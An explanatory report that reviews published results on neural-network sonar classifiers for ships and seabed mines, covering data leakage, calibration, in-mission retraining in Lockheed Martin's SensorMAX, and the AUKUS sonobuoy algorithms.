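A neural network trained on ship noise can be small. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 157,000 weights that reached a macro F1 score of 0.72 on DeepShip recordings kept out of training. The F1 score of a class is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct reports of that class, FP the number of false reports and FN the number of misses. Macro F1 is the average over all classes. On the recordings used to choose between models, the small network scored 0.65, while ResNet18, a standard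 convolutional network about 70 times larger, scored 0.61.

A transformer cuts the spectrogram into patches, often 16 by 16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then calculates how relevant each patch is to every other patch and uses the results to combine their information, so the start of a clip can affect how the network treats the end. Transformers usually need far more examples than a labelled collection of ship noise provides, so researchers pretrain them on other sound, often AudioSet, a collection of more than two million YouTube clips. Researchers commonly hide parts of each spectrogram and train the network to predict them, which requires no labels. They then add a small classifier and train it on ship noise, either freezing the pretrained weights or letting them change too.

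Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) compared 16 pretrained models with frozen weights in *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*. BEATs, a transformer for general audio, scored highest on DeepShip, with 65.4%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, reached 56.4% from spectrograms alone. Pretraining on underwater sound gave no advantage. A Google model for whale calls reached only 45.9% on DeepShip, while Wav2Vec 2.0, which was pretrained on English speech, scored highest on ShipsEar, with 78%.

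Cao and colleagues found much the same when they pretrained a transformer called EAT from scratch. With its weights frozen, EAT classified 61.75% of DeepShip clips correctly after pretraining on AudioSet, 61.35% after pretraining on underwater recordings and 62.45% after both. Accuracy was higher when all the weights could change during training on ships, at 65.6% for an AudioSet version of EAT and 68.1% for BEATs. ResNet50, a convolutional network, reached only 39.5%. This is weak evidence against convolutional networks, because Cao and colleagues trained all three models for ten passes through the data, which suits a pretrained transformer but may have left ResNet50 undertrained.

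Another option is to combine networks. In a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Cognitive Passive Sonar Classification Using Integrated Multi-Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Fusion*, Hunter (2025) concluded that fusing three convolutional networks could substantially improve existing passive sonar systems. Combining networks helps less if they make the same mistakes.

Other researchers report much higher accuracies. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted SenseVoiceSmall, a speech model trained on 300,000 hours of sound, and got over 99% on both collections. Soti and colleagues got 99.1% on ShipsEar with a convolutional network of only two layers. The table compares some of these results.

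| Network | Collection | Separation of test and training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseVoiceSmall, all weights retrained | DeepShip | Not stated | 99.3% |
| ResNet18 | DeepShip | Not stated | 95.9% |
| BEATs, all weights retrained | DeepShip | By ship | 68.1% |
| EAT, all weights retrained | DeepShip | By ship | 65.6% |
| BEATs, frozen | DeepShip | By date | 65.4% |
| ResNet50 | DeepShip | By ship | 39.5% |
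| Two-layer convolutional network | ShipsEar | Impossible to check | 99.1% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, frozen | ShipsEar | By recording | 78.0% |

### Recognising the recording instead of the ship

The most likely reason for the gap between 65% and 99% is data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. An average DeepShip recording lasts less than five minutes and yields about 55 five-second clips, all with the same ship, speed, weather and hydrophone. If a researcher shuffles all the clips before dividing them, the training set will contain clips from the same recordings as most test clips. The network can then score well by recognising the recording, even if it has learned little about what tankers have in common.

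Huang and colleagues do not state that they kept all clips from the same recording together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Their test set contains almost exactly a tenth of the clips in every DeepShip class, for example 762 of 7,621 cargo clips. Shuffling individual clips before dividing them would give this result, but assigning whole recordings of uneven length probably would not.

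Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect directly by training the same networks twice, once with the audio divided at random between training and testing, and once with each ship's recordings used for only one of the two. Besides DeepShip and their own collection, they used VTUAD, a smaller collection from the same observatory. The table gives the accuracies with mel bands. Swin and ViT are transformers and MobileNet is a convolutional network, all pretrained on photographs.

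| Collection | Network | Ships in both sets | Ships kept apart | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | Swin | 71.0% | 58.8% | 12 |
| VTUAD | Swin | 88.8% | 41.6% | 47 |
| UniqueShip | Swin | 82.6% | 66.5% | 16 |
| UniqueShip | ViT | 83.7% | 65.0% | 19 |
| UniqueShip | MobileNet | 72.8% | 61.7% | 11 |

Leakage can also change which network looks best. On UniqueShip, ViT leads when the same ships appear in both the training and test sets, and Swin leads when they don't. The DeepShip figure for separate ships is imprecise, with a standard deviation of almost 8 points across five divisions of the data. That much variation isn't surprising, since a tenth of the 17 tugs is only one or two.

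Hummel and colleagues found out why leakage happens so easily. They used an algorithm to group the outputs of the frozen BEATs model without labels, then scored how well the groups matched the ship types and the recordings, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. For DeepShip, the score was 0.13 for ship type and 0.62 for recording. The outputs still contained some information about ship type, as a small classifier trained on them reached 65.4%. When they shuffled the ship types among the recordings and trained the classifier again, its score fell to 22.9%, about what guessing among four classes would give.

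Soti and colleagues distrust their own 99.1% accuracy on ShipsEar because the processed clips can no longer be traced to their original recordings. They cite another team that kept training and test recordings separate and got 64% on ShipsEar with ResNet18, or 70% with an improved method. They also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95.13% on DeepShip, but their version classified only 62.13% of the clips outside the training set correctly, compared with 99.47% of those in it. The original study also reported dividing the data by recording, but its description omits some details, so the cause of the gap between the published and reproduced results remains unknown.

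*Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that almost no previous work had disclosed how it divided its data, which makes older results hard to check. The paper's proposed split of ShipsEar never puts parts of the same recording in both the training and test data. However, it leaves only one test recording each for dredgers, fishing boats and mussel boats, so one unusual recording could decide the result for a whole class.

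Even when no recording is used for both training and testing, a network may be tested on ships it trained on, because the same ship may pass the hydrophone many times. Hummel and colleagues divided DeepShip by date, training on recordings up to November 2017 and testing on later ones. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025), which uses the same division, reports that almost 60% of the test samples came from new ships, so the other 40% or so came from ships the network had already trained on. Collections can also contain the same passage more than once. Tyagi found such duplicates in IARA, a Brazilian collection, and merging them reduced the apparent success at recognising individual ships by 16 to 21 points.

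The best way to improve accuracy is to record more ships. Hashemi and colleagues gained 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points each time they doubled the number of ships, but only 0.8 to 1.3 points when they doubled the hours of sound. But if that trend continued, raising their best result from 66.5% to 90% would take about nine more doublings, or well over a million ships, and the world has only a few hundred submarines.

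### Different water, sensors and noise

Even when a classifier is tested on unfamiliar ships, the recordings usually come from the same hydrophones in the same strait as the training data. A submarine uses its sonar in other waters and seasons, where differences from the training data can lower accuracy further. The effect of season on ship classifiers is hard to isolate. Hummel and colleagues suspect that seasonal changes lowered their results on the DeepShip dataset, but the later recordings also include new ships.

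Qian, An and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, tested several kinds of shift between training and test conditions on a related task, identifying seven kinds of transmitted signal, most of them used for underwater communication. They simulated how these signals would travel at three places in the South China Sea, using real monthly sound-speed profiles, and trained a network on eight of the resulting 12 environments. Its accuracy was 95.3% on new signals in familiar conditions, but averaged 74.6% over three harder sets, which tested stronger noise, the four remaining environments, and unfamiliar frequencies and signalling rates. The set with new environments also had stronger noise than the training data, so the new environments may account for only part of the drop on that set.

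Qian and colleagues addressed this problem by giving the network three different descriptions of each signal and letting it rely less on one of them when that description was unhelpful. Without any training on real recordings, the network reached 91.1% and 94.9% on recordings from two sea trials in March and November 2025, against about 75% and 72% for the best competing method. Simulation can therefore prepare a classifier for use at sea, at least when engineers know the exact form of the signal, which they don't for the noise of a submarine that nobody has recorded.

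A network's accuracy may also depend on which hydrophones made its training recordings. Cao and colleagues added recordings of other ships to the DeepShip training set. Recordings from the hydrophones used for DeepShip raised EAT's accuracy from 65.6% to 68.2%, while recordings from different hydrophones raised it only to 66.0%. BEATs gained 1.3 points from the same hydrophones and 0.7 from different ones. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by several points, so the differences could be due to chance. After Tyagi trained a network further on recordings from a second observatory, it became better at recognising the ships in those recordings, but no better at recognising other ships there.

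Huang and colleagues went furthest, training on DeepShip recordings from Canada and testing on ShipsEar's passenger ships from Spain. Their three convolutional networks had reached 92% to 96% accuracy on DeepShip, but classified only 59% to 68% of the Spanish clips correctly. The speech model classified 80% of the clips correctly, and 97% of the full recordings (29 of 30). Every ship in the test was a passenger ship, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate, which is how often a model labels other ships as passenger ships.

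Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of performance in noise, using simulated active sonar. They used neural networks to detect target echoes in one-second segments of sound. Their transformer, pretrained on sound in air, found 89.5% of the echoes when the signal was 10 dB stronger than the noise and 83.7% when it was 10 dB weaker. The detection rate of a smaller, older type of network fell from 77.2% to 53.1%. Pretraining seems to have helped, though the training and test signals all came from the same simulator.

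If engineers can't anticipate the conditions, they can retrain the classifier at sea, which some sonobuoy projects are trying.

### Contacts of no known class

A softmax classifier divides 100% probability among the classes it was trained on, so it gives a new kind of contact a familiar label. Tyagi's network instead compares a contact with previously recorded ships. It converts the recording of each ship's passage into a list of 512 numbers, and similar lists suggest the same ship. If no stored list is similar enough, the system can report an unknown contact. Operators can add a new ship by storing its list, without retraining the network.

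The system is far from reliable at identifying individual ships. Tyagi compared 96 passages with 98 other stored passages from 40 ships. The network's first choice was the right ship in 25% of cases, and an automated version of traditional sonar analysis, which matches steady tones, was right in 26%. Combining the two methods gave Tyagi's best result, 35%. Cao and colleagues got 53% when they trained EAT to tell 50 individual ships apart, but every test clip came from one of those 50 ships, so they did not test whether the network could recognize that a ship was not in the set.

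Tyagi did not directly measure rejection either, because every ship in the test had another passage in the store. The closest measurement was the probability that a true match scores higher in similarity than a false one, which was 0.82. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would be a d′ (the distance between their means in standard deviations) of about 1.3, compared with about 4 for a detector with 95% hits and 1% false alarms. Under the same assumption, a threshold that accepted 1% of false matches would accept only about 15% of true ones. Because the system compares each contact with nearly 100 stored passages, it would still produce about one false match per contact.

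Tyagi recommends the system only for giving a human analyst a shortlist, even though Tyagi works for a company and has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

An opponent may also try to deceive a classifier, which the survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) treats as a separate robustness problem.

### How far to trust the network's confidence

A classifier that is right 65% of the time can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to trust, which depends on its calibration. As *Uncertainty Calibration for Deep Audio Classifiers* (2022) explains, if a well-calibrated model assigns a class a 40% probability on many clips, about 40% of those clips belong to that class. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy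 in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a network classifies 100 clips with 95% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 with 55% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps are 25 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 15 points.

The ShipsEar and DeepShip studies above judge classifiers mainly by accuracy and F1 score, so it remains unclear how well the classifiers' confidence is calibrated. They are probably overconfident, because training penalizes any score below 100% for the right class and so keeps raising confidence even after the network classifies nearly every training clip correctly. In Soti and colleagues' attempted reproduction, accuracy was 99% on the training clips and 62% on clips the network had not trained on. If the network was about as confident on both, its confidence on the new clips was almost 40 percentage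 points too high.

The nearest measurements come from other kinds of sound. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) covers the speech recogniser Whisper, whose errors began to rise quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech. Its calibration held until the noise was 5 to 10 dB stronger. Beyond that, even answers with a confidence of 70% or more were wrong increasingly often. A sonar classifier that behaved like this would be most misleading with faint contacts, for which the crew has the least other evidence.

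The Whisper study uses temperature scaling to correct only the answers that seem overconfident. The software divides the raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax step. In the earlier example of four ship types, a temperature of 2 would lower the cargo ship's share from 53% to 40% without changing the order of the classes. Engineers normally choose the temperature using recordings they kept out of training, so it may be wrong in waters unlike those where the recordings were made. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* raises a similar concern about bird recorders.

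 That paper, from 2025, describes calibration that varies between settings, so a confidence threshold that works at one site may fail at the next.

### What an accuracy figure tells a captain

If no ship was in both the training and test recordings, an accuracy of 66% means that the network identified the correct ship type in about two in three short clips of new ships, usually within 2 km of a hydrophone also used in training. If some ships were in both, the figure may mostly reflect memorization of the training recordings, and a captain can't use it to predict performance on a new contact.

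A crew usually listens to a contact for much longer than five seconds, but the extra listening time helps less than one might expect. Soti and colleagues tested a simple statistical classifier on DeepShip and got a macro F1 score of 0.62 on single clips, which rose only to 0.70 when they combined all the clips of each recording. If the errors were independent, combining about 55 clips would make the answer nearly certain, so the classifier evidently tends to repeat the same mistake about the same ship.

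Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict whether their network would classify a clip correctly. Given only the ship's identity and draught, the program was right 77% of the time, compared with 62% for always predicting success. Given only the ship's distance, it barely improved on that 62%. A captain who waits for a wrong label to change may therefore see it repeated and become more confident in it.

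Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Hashemi and colleagues' network most often confused cargo ships with tankers, which would rarely matter to a submarine captain. Mistaking a submarine for a trawler could be fatal, but none of these public tests includes a submarine. UniqueShip leaves out recordings with two or more ships near the hydrophone, so its results don't cover the crowded waters where the AN/BQQ-10 performed poorly.

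A captain would need to know the hit rate for submarines and the false alarm rate for everything else, at a stated range and noise level, in unfamiliar water. A navy can estimate these rates from its own recordings, but the estimates are very uncertain if the recordings include only a few submarines. If a network correctly identified all five submarines in a test, its true hit rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

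## Sonobuoy classifiers that are retrained during a mission

A classifier normally keeps the weights it had when engineers installed it, so it can't learn from sounds a crew records during a mission. In the summer of 2026, the US Navy and the defence company Lockheed Martin tested SensorMAX, a system that can learn during a mission. Operators on the ground taught it new sounds and sent the updated classifier to helicopters by radio. Retraining during a mission could help with distribution shift and with vessels nobody has recorded before, but it could also spread a mistake to every aircraft within minutes.

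### SensorMAX at RIMPAC

RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific) is a multinational naval exercise that takes place around Hawaii every two years. The 2026 exercise ran from 24 June to 31 July, according to Naval Technology. Two MH-60R helicopters, which the US Navy flies from its warships to hunt submarines, dropped sonobuoys and ran SensorMAX on the sound that came back. Almost everything public about the trial comes from the manufacturer. Lockheed Martin (2026) describes a repeating cycle:

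1. Sonobuoys pick up an unfamiliar sound, and the system sends the data to a ground station.
2. Operators label the sound.
3. They retrain the classifier on it, which takes less than five minutes.
4. They send a small update to the helicopters over an encrypted link.

The five minutes cover only the retraining. The company gives no total for the whole cycle, and labelling could easily take longer than training.

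The company also says a crew can manage up to eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with older equipment. This figure doesn't measure how accurately the software classifies sounds. If the false alarm rate per feed stays the same, eight feeds will produce twice as many false alarms as four, and the same crew will have to check them.

Lockheed Martin claims the exercise proved that helicopters with this software can detect and track threats faster and more effectively than with traditional methods. It published no hit rate, false alarm rate, detection range, or number of missions or new sounds, and it described the target only as "an undersea threat". Most importantly, it did not compare the classifier's accuracy before and after an update, so outsiders can't tell whether the retraining helped.

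The only public performance figure comes from an earlier trial. Fabey reports in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* that the company's engineer Richard Whitfield said SensorMAX cut the time to first detect a standard training target by seven and a half minutes, when his team had expected about five. A submarine moving at 8 knots covers one nautical mile in seven and a half minutes, so the improvement could matter. But Whitfield did not give the detection time without SensorMAX, the number of runs or the number of false alarms. As with the US Navy's comparison of APB-09 and APB-11, faster detection may partly reflect a lower threshold for reporting targets.

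Whitfield said the Navy then asked for a trial "on the real thing" at RIMPAC, where initial identification went better than expected. He considers SensorMAX ready for operations. Fabey notes that the Navy is not discussing its plans.

### Why retraining can take only minutes

Lockheed Martin's product page *SensorMAX* describes classifiers smaller than a megabyte that can be retrained on consumer-grade graphics processors. They build on the company's Spectral Foundation Model, which interprets sound and other signals by their frequencies. The company has not published the design, but these details fit the approach that Hummel and colleagues tested on ship noise, in which engineers freeze a large pretrained network and train only a small classifier on its output.

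If the frozen network turns each five-second clip into 512 numbers, the classifier needs 512 weights and a constant for each class. With 20 classes, that makes 20 × 513 = 10,260 adjustable numbers, which take up about 41 kilobytes at four bytes each. A new class adds only 513 more. A five-minute recording contains 60 clips, and the computer has to run each one through the large network only once. It can then repeat the classifier's much smaller calculation thousands of times.

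The update is also quick to send. A full megabyte would take 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second. Five minutes of the original sound from one sonobuoy, at 20,000 measurements a second and two bytes each, comes to 12 megabytes, which would take 16 minutes over the same link. The company also advertises retraining on the device itself, which would avoid the delay of sending the sound, but at RIMPAC the ground operators did the retraining.

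### What a crew could gain

Retraining during a mission most clearly helps with a new vessel, which the classifier might otherwise mislabel until the next software version. A recording from one helicopter could improve another's classifier on the same day.

Retraining could also adapt the classifier to local conditions. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC*, acoustic signatures vary with the ocean, the vessel and the sensor. Retraining on a few recordings from the area might correct an error the classifier makes repeatedly there.

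In the earlier example of one submarine among 1,000 contacts, about ten alarms were false and 9% of all alarms were real. Suppose six of the ten false alarms came from one local type of fishing boat. If operators retrained the classifier to recognise that type without lowering the hit rate, about 19% of alarms would be real. However, the classifier would then be more likely to miss a submarine that sounds like the fishing boat.

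### One wrong label on every aircraft

The label for a new sound has to come from someone who knows what made it. The organisers of an exercise know which submarine is taking part, but in war the operator may have little evidence beyond the sound itself.

An operator who mistakes a trawler for a submarine normally misleads one crew about one contact. If the operator also retrains the classifier on a recording of the trawler labelled as a submarine, every aircraft that receives the update may repeat the mistake when it encounters a similar trawler. A network can often tolerate a few wrong labels among many correct ones, but if a new class consists of a single five-minute recording divided into 60 clips, mislabelling the recording gives every clip in the class the wrong label.

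Agreement between two helicopter crews is much weaker evidence when both use the same faulty classifier, because their errors are not independent. If both report the same trawler as a submarine, the second report adds almost no evidence.

Mistaking a submarine for a fishing boat is more dangerous than the reverse, because a crew has little reason to recheck a contact labeled as a fishing boat. An opponent could try to cause either mistake, for example with a decoy that plays misleading sounds. Encryption protects the update on its way to the helicopter but doesn't prevent or correct a wrong label.

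A second operator could reduce the risk by labelling the sound without seeing the first operator's answer. Evidence from another sensor would be better still. According to the UK Defence Journal, the MH-60R also carries a dipping sonar, and operators could use the echo from an active pulse to check a label based on engine noise. The company says it tracks the origin of its training data, which should help staff find and remove a bad recording, but only after someone notices the mistake.

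### Losing older classes

A neural network that trains only on new examples tends to get worse at what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on a clip raises the score of its labelled class and lowers the scores of the others. If every clip in a session belongs to the new class, no clip raises the scores of the old classes or lowers the score of the new one.

Suppose the classifier gives a trawler a raw score of 2.0 for "trawler" and 0 for a newly added submarine class. For those two classes alone, softmax converts the scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If careless retraining then raises the submarine score by 3 for nearly every sound, the probabilities become 27% and 73%, and the classifier reports the trawler as a submarine.

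Freezing the large network limits the damage, because its description of each sound stays the same, but the small classifier can still get worse at recognising older classes. Engineers usually counter this by mixing examples of those classes into every training session. With 60 clips for each of 20 older classes, the ground station would need 1,200 examples. Storing only the 512 numbers for each clip would take about 2.5 megabytes, so neither storage nor computing time is a serious obstacle. Lockheed Martin does not say whether SensorMAX mixes in older examples, and it has published no figures on how well an updated classifier recognises older classes.

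Tyagi's method of comparing a contact with stored recordings avoids this kind of forgetting, because adding a ship doesn't change the recordings of the others. But each added recording is another one that a contact could match by mistake.

### What there is time to test

A computer can check a small classifier against thousands of stored clips in seconds. If the classifier raises no false alarms on 300 independent contacts, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 contacts with no false alarms. These must be separate contacts in conditions like those of the mission, because 3,000 clips of the same few ships would prove much less.

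The new class is harder to test because the only recording of the vessel may be the one used to retrain the classifier. Operators could set aside some clips for testing, but these would share the same sonobuoy, weather and background noise as the training clips. As in the studies of ship noise with data leakage, a classifier could do well on the test clips by recognising the recording conditions and still miss the same submarine the next day.

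A more useful test would be to train the classifier on sound from one helicopter's sonobuoys and try it on sound from the other's, preferably after the submarine had changed speed or distance. Until that test was done, the new version could run in the background while the crew continued to use the old one. Operators could compare the two whenever their classifications differed.

All of this takes time, and a crew hunting a submarine may prefer an untested update to none. The US Navy already accepts a similar risk on its submarines, where most operational testing ends after new software has deployed.

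### Aircraft with different versions

A helicopter that is out of radio range may miss a classifier update. If one crew then reports a submarine and another reports a trawler, they may have picked up different sounds or be running different versions of the classifier. Comparing confidence scores won't resolve the disagreement, because retraining can change how a classifier's confidence relates to its accuracy.

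If every reported classification carried a version number, the crews could at least see why they disagreed. Each aircraft could also keep the last fully tested version so its crew could return to it. Updating every aircraft at once would prevent mismatches, but crews would lose the chance to catch an error in the new version by comparing its results with those of an older one.

Retraining also gives a ground operator more influence over the crew's decision, because the operator can change SensorMAX's advice in the middle of a hunt. SensorMAX only gives advice, but the MH-60R carries torpedoes, and Lockheed Martin advertises a shorter time between detection and engagement. The company does not say whether the crew has to approve an update or how the crew learns what has changed.

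### The AUKUS algorithm for P-8A aircraft

Australia, the UK and the US are jointly developing sonobuoy software for the P-8A Poseidon, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The work is part of AUKUS, their security partnership. Pillar I of AUKUS covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, and Pillar II covers other advanced technologies.

In December 2023, the AUKUS defence ministers said they had demonstrated common AI algorithms and would deploy them on the P-8A and other systems to process data from each country's sonobuoys (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement*, 2023). The British defence laboratory Dstl (2023) reported that UK algorithms had recently processed data aboard US patrol aircraft for the first time.

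The agreement to share is significant. Sonobuoy data is sensitive even among close allies because it reveals what a country can detect and what it is tracking, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year*. The Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told the outlet that the algorithm would enter use before the end of 2024, though he expected the countries' timetables to differ somewhat.

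By September 2024, the ministers were saying that they had "demonstrated and deployed" the algorithms on P-8As, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS statement* (2024). These were presumably American aircraft, since no Australian P-8A flew with the AI until Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, and in 2026 the British were still only planning to use it.

The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) describes the system as a digital assistant. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads work on responsible AI at an Australian air force innovation unit, called it "a helper, not a decider". Michael Moore, the project's Australian lead, said the team had tested new versions of the algorithms against each other in a US Navy exercise that March. The US Navy's submarine trials at sea lacked this kind of direct comparison. However, the department gives no results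 from the tests, and no figures for its claim that the models help crews find and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone.

The UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament on 2 June 2026, in the written answer *AUKUS* (2026), that the partners had developed algorithms "for use on AUKUS nations’ P8 aircraft". A follow-up question asked whether AI had yet been deployed on the Royal Air Force's P-8s. In the ministry's *Boeing P-8* (2026), dated 10 June, the minister Luke Pollard replied that the algorithms "are planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future" and that the UK was meanwhile benefiting from its partners' data and experience. He did not answer the question directly, but an undated page from the Royal Australian Air Force confirms that the RAF aircraft did not yet have the algorithms. The ministry does not appear to have announced a change since.

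The delay is striking because British algorithms were already running on American aircraft in 2023. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (April 2026) made a wider complaint, calling progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and warning that it was "rapidly losing credibility".

None of the three governments has said that it retrains the P-8A algorithm during a mission. But the partners are developing an AI Toolbox that would let them "rapidly train, re-train and share AI models", as the UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament, and have tested early versions at a British army experiment. If they use it for sonar, a wrong label from one country could affect the classifiers on all three countries' aircraft. A country might protect its secrets by sharing a classifier without the recordings used to train it, but its partners could not then check the labels or use those recordings to prevent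 forgetting.

### What Atlantic Bastion has put in the water

Britain also wants to connect its patrol aircraft to Atlantic Bastion, a wider network meant to find submarines and other underwater threats in the North Atlantic. According to the UK Defence Journal, defence minister Al Carns described Atlantic Bastion as "a portfolio of programmes" and mentioned the AUKUS algorithm as part of the related work.

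When the government launched the programme in late 2025, it described a network of warships, RAF patrol aircraft and uncrewed craft that would use AI to analyse underwater sound. Tom's Hardware reported that deployment at sea was due to begin in 2026. The warships and patrol aircraft already operate, but they predate the programme. The government does not seem to have confirmed publicly that any part of the new acoustic network is in service.

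In October 2026, after a week of AUKUS trials in San Diego, the British government said it would lead AUKUS's development of three payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, including an anti-submarine sensor that the vehicles can deploy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* says all three countries' fleets will be able to use the payloads from 2027. The ministry expects the payloads to help with surveillance in the Euro-Atlantic, so they could also serve Atlantic Bastion.

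## Automatic recognition of mines in sonar images

A mine lying on the seabed makes no noise, so a crew can't find it by listening. Navies instead image the seabed with active sonar, which they increasingly send through suspected minefields on uncrewed underwater vehicles. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software then marks likely mines in the images. Public tests of this software are more informative than those of submarine classifiers, because researchers can lay dummy mines at known positions and count how many the software finds.

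### How sonar makes a picture of the seabed

A side-scan sonar sends pulses out to the left and right of the vehicle. An echo that arrives after 40 milliseconds comes from 30 metres away. The software turns the echoes of each pulse into a line of pixels, with stronger echoes shown brighter, and adds a new line for every pulse as the vehicle moves forward.

A mine that stands above the seabed usually reflects sound strongly and appears as a bright spot, or highlight. It also blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, leaving a dark shadow. *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Object Detection Architectures for Automatic Target Recognition* (Powarzyński, Sigiel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shadow gives information about the object's height and orientation.

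On a flat seabed, the length of the shadow follows from similar triangles. If the sonar is at height H and the object has height h and lies at horizontal distance x, then

shadow length = x × h ÷ (H − h)

When a sonar is 5 metres above the seabed, a mine 44 cm tall casts a shadow about 2.9 metres long at a distance of 30 metres, but only about 1 metre long at 10 metres. If the mine sinks halfway into the mud at 30 metres, its shadow shrinks to 1.4 metres. The same mine can therefore look quite different on two passes.

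Side-scan images also lose detail with distance because the beam spreads. A beam 0.33 degrees wide covers 17 cm of seabed at 30 metres and 58 cm at 100 metres. At 100 metres, a mine a metre across appears as little more than a blur.

Synthetic aperture sonar keeps its resolution at long range by combining echoes from many pulses as if they came from one very long array. The width of a beam in radians is roughly the wavelength λ divided by the array's length D, so at range R the beam covers a strip of seabed Rλ/D wide. Any one spot stays in the beam while the vehicle travels that distance, so the software can imitate an array of that length. Because the sound travels both ways, the imitated array can separate points λ ÷ (2Rλ/D) = D/(2R) radians apart. At range R that is a distance of D/2, which depends on neither range nor wavelength. A sonar 10 cm long can therefore in principle show details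 of 5 cm at any distance where the echo is strong enough. The software needs the vehicle's path to within a small fraction of a wavelength, often a few millimetres, or the picture blurs.

In November 2026, the US Navy ordered two mine-hunting modules for $53.9 million from a Thales subsidiary that makes a towed sonar of this type, according to Seapower Magazine's *Thales selected to deliver next-generation mine-hunting capability for the U.S. Navy* (2026).

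### From survey to neutralisation

The vehicle surveys an area in parallel lines. At 1.8 metres per second, with a usable image out to 30 metres on each side, it needs almost nine hours to cover one square nautical mile if the lines do not overlap.

Detection finds anything in the images that stands out from the seabed. Classification assesses whether its size, shape and shadow resemble a mine's. Identification establishes whether it is a mine, and usually requires a closer look by camera or diver, since an oil drum can have the same outline as a cylindrical mine. Neutralisation normally means placing an explosive charge next to the mine.

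A different vehicle often carries out the later steps and has to find the contact again. In the *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, a 2026 contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit with the US Navy, vehicles started from a position accurate to 5 to 10 metres. They had to find the object, send enough data to an operations centre for a person to identify it, and wait for approval before destroying it. The unit wanted the operator to make no more than three decisions per contact. ATR only provides advice, whereas the vehicles in this contest could destroy an object with human approval.

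### Five detectors and three dummy mines

Powarzyński and colleagues, at the Polish Naval Academy, tested five neural networks on side-scan images from two types of underwater vehicle. They used three steel dummies. Two were modelled on the Manta, a mine 44 cm high and almost a metre across, and the third was a cylinder 1.7 metres long. The vehicles passed the dummies repeatedly, at different distances and angles.

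The development data came from five missions. The team cut the images into 12,066 overlapping square patches and drew boxes around 3,778 appearances of the Mantas, 2,400 of the cylinder and 12,075 of other objects. They had already discarded 717 patches that they couldn't label confidently, 648 of them from the Manta group, so the results don't cover the hardest images. They kept two further missions, Test A and Test B, out of development.

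An object detector draws a box around each suspected mine and assigns each box a class and a confidence score. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one, while SSD, RetinaNet and YOLOX do both at once. DETR uses a transformer. All five were first trained on ordinary photographs.

The study's main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector ranks real targets above false ones and draws its boxes in the right place. The table gives this score for the two classes of dummy mine, followed by the number of labelled appearances each detector found on Test B and its false alarms on patches without a dummy. Both counts use a confidence threshold of 0.30.

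| Detector | Score in development | Score on Test A | Score on Test B | Found on Test B (of 251) | False alarms on Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.568 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 96 | 81,939 |
| YOLOX | 0.547 | 0.289 | 0.084 | 144 | 17,305 |
| RetinaNet | 0.537 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 48 | 69,364 |
| SSD | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.065 | 138 | 31,510 |
| DETR | 0.497 | 0.330 | 0.060 | 130 | 100,496 |

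The development scores predicted performance on Test A poorly. Faster R-CNN had the highest development score but came last on Test A. One reason is data leakage, as in the studies of ship noise. Neighbouring patches overlapped by half, and the team assigned each patch separately to training or validation, so the two sets could contain the same parts of an image.

On Test A, SSD, YOLOX and DETR found all 21 labelled appearances. On Test B, the best detector, YOLOX, had a hit rate (which computer scientists call recall) of only 57%. Some of the misses are less serious than they sound, because a box counted only if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A box 20 pixels square that is 7 pixels too far to one side would not count, although an analyst who looked at it would see the mine.

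False alarms were the bigger problem. On Test B, YOLOX made 144 correct reports and 17,305 false ones on patches without a dummy, so fewer than 1% of its reports were correct. Because the patches overlap, a single rock or mine can be counted up to four times. Powarzyński and colleagues calculated precision, the share of reports that are correct, only on patches that contained a dummy. Even there, it never exceeded 5.2% for the cylinder. For SSD on Test A, the published precision implies about 12 false cylinders per patch with a dummy, compared with one false alarm for every four patches without one. The team does not explain this difference, so the raw counts are probably more reliable.

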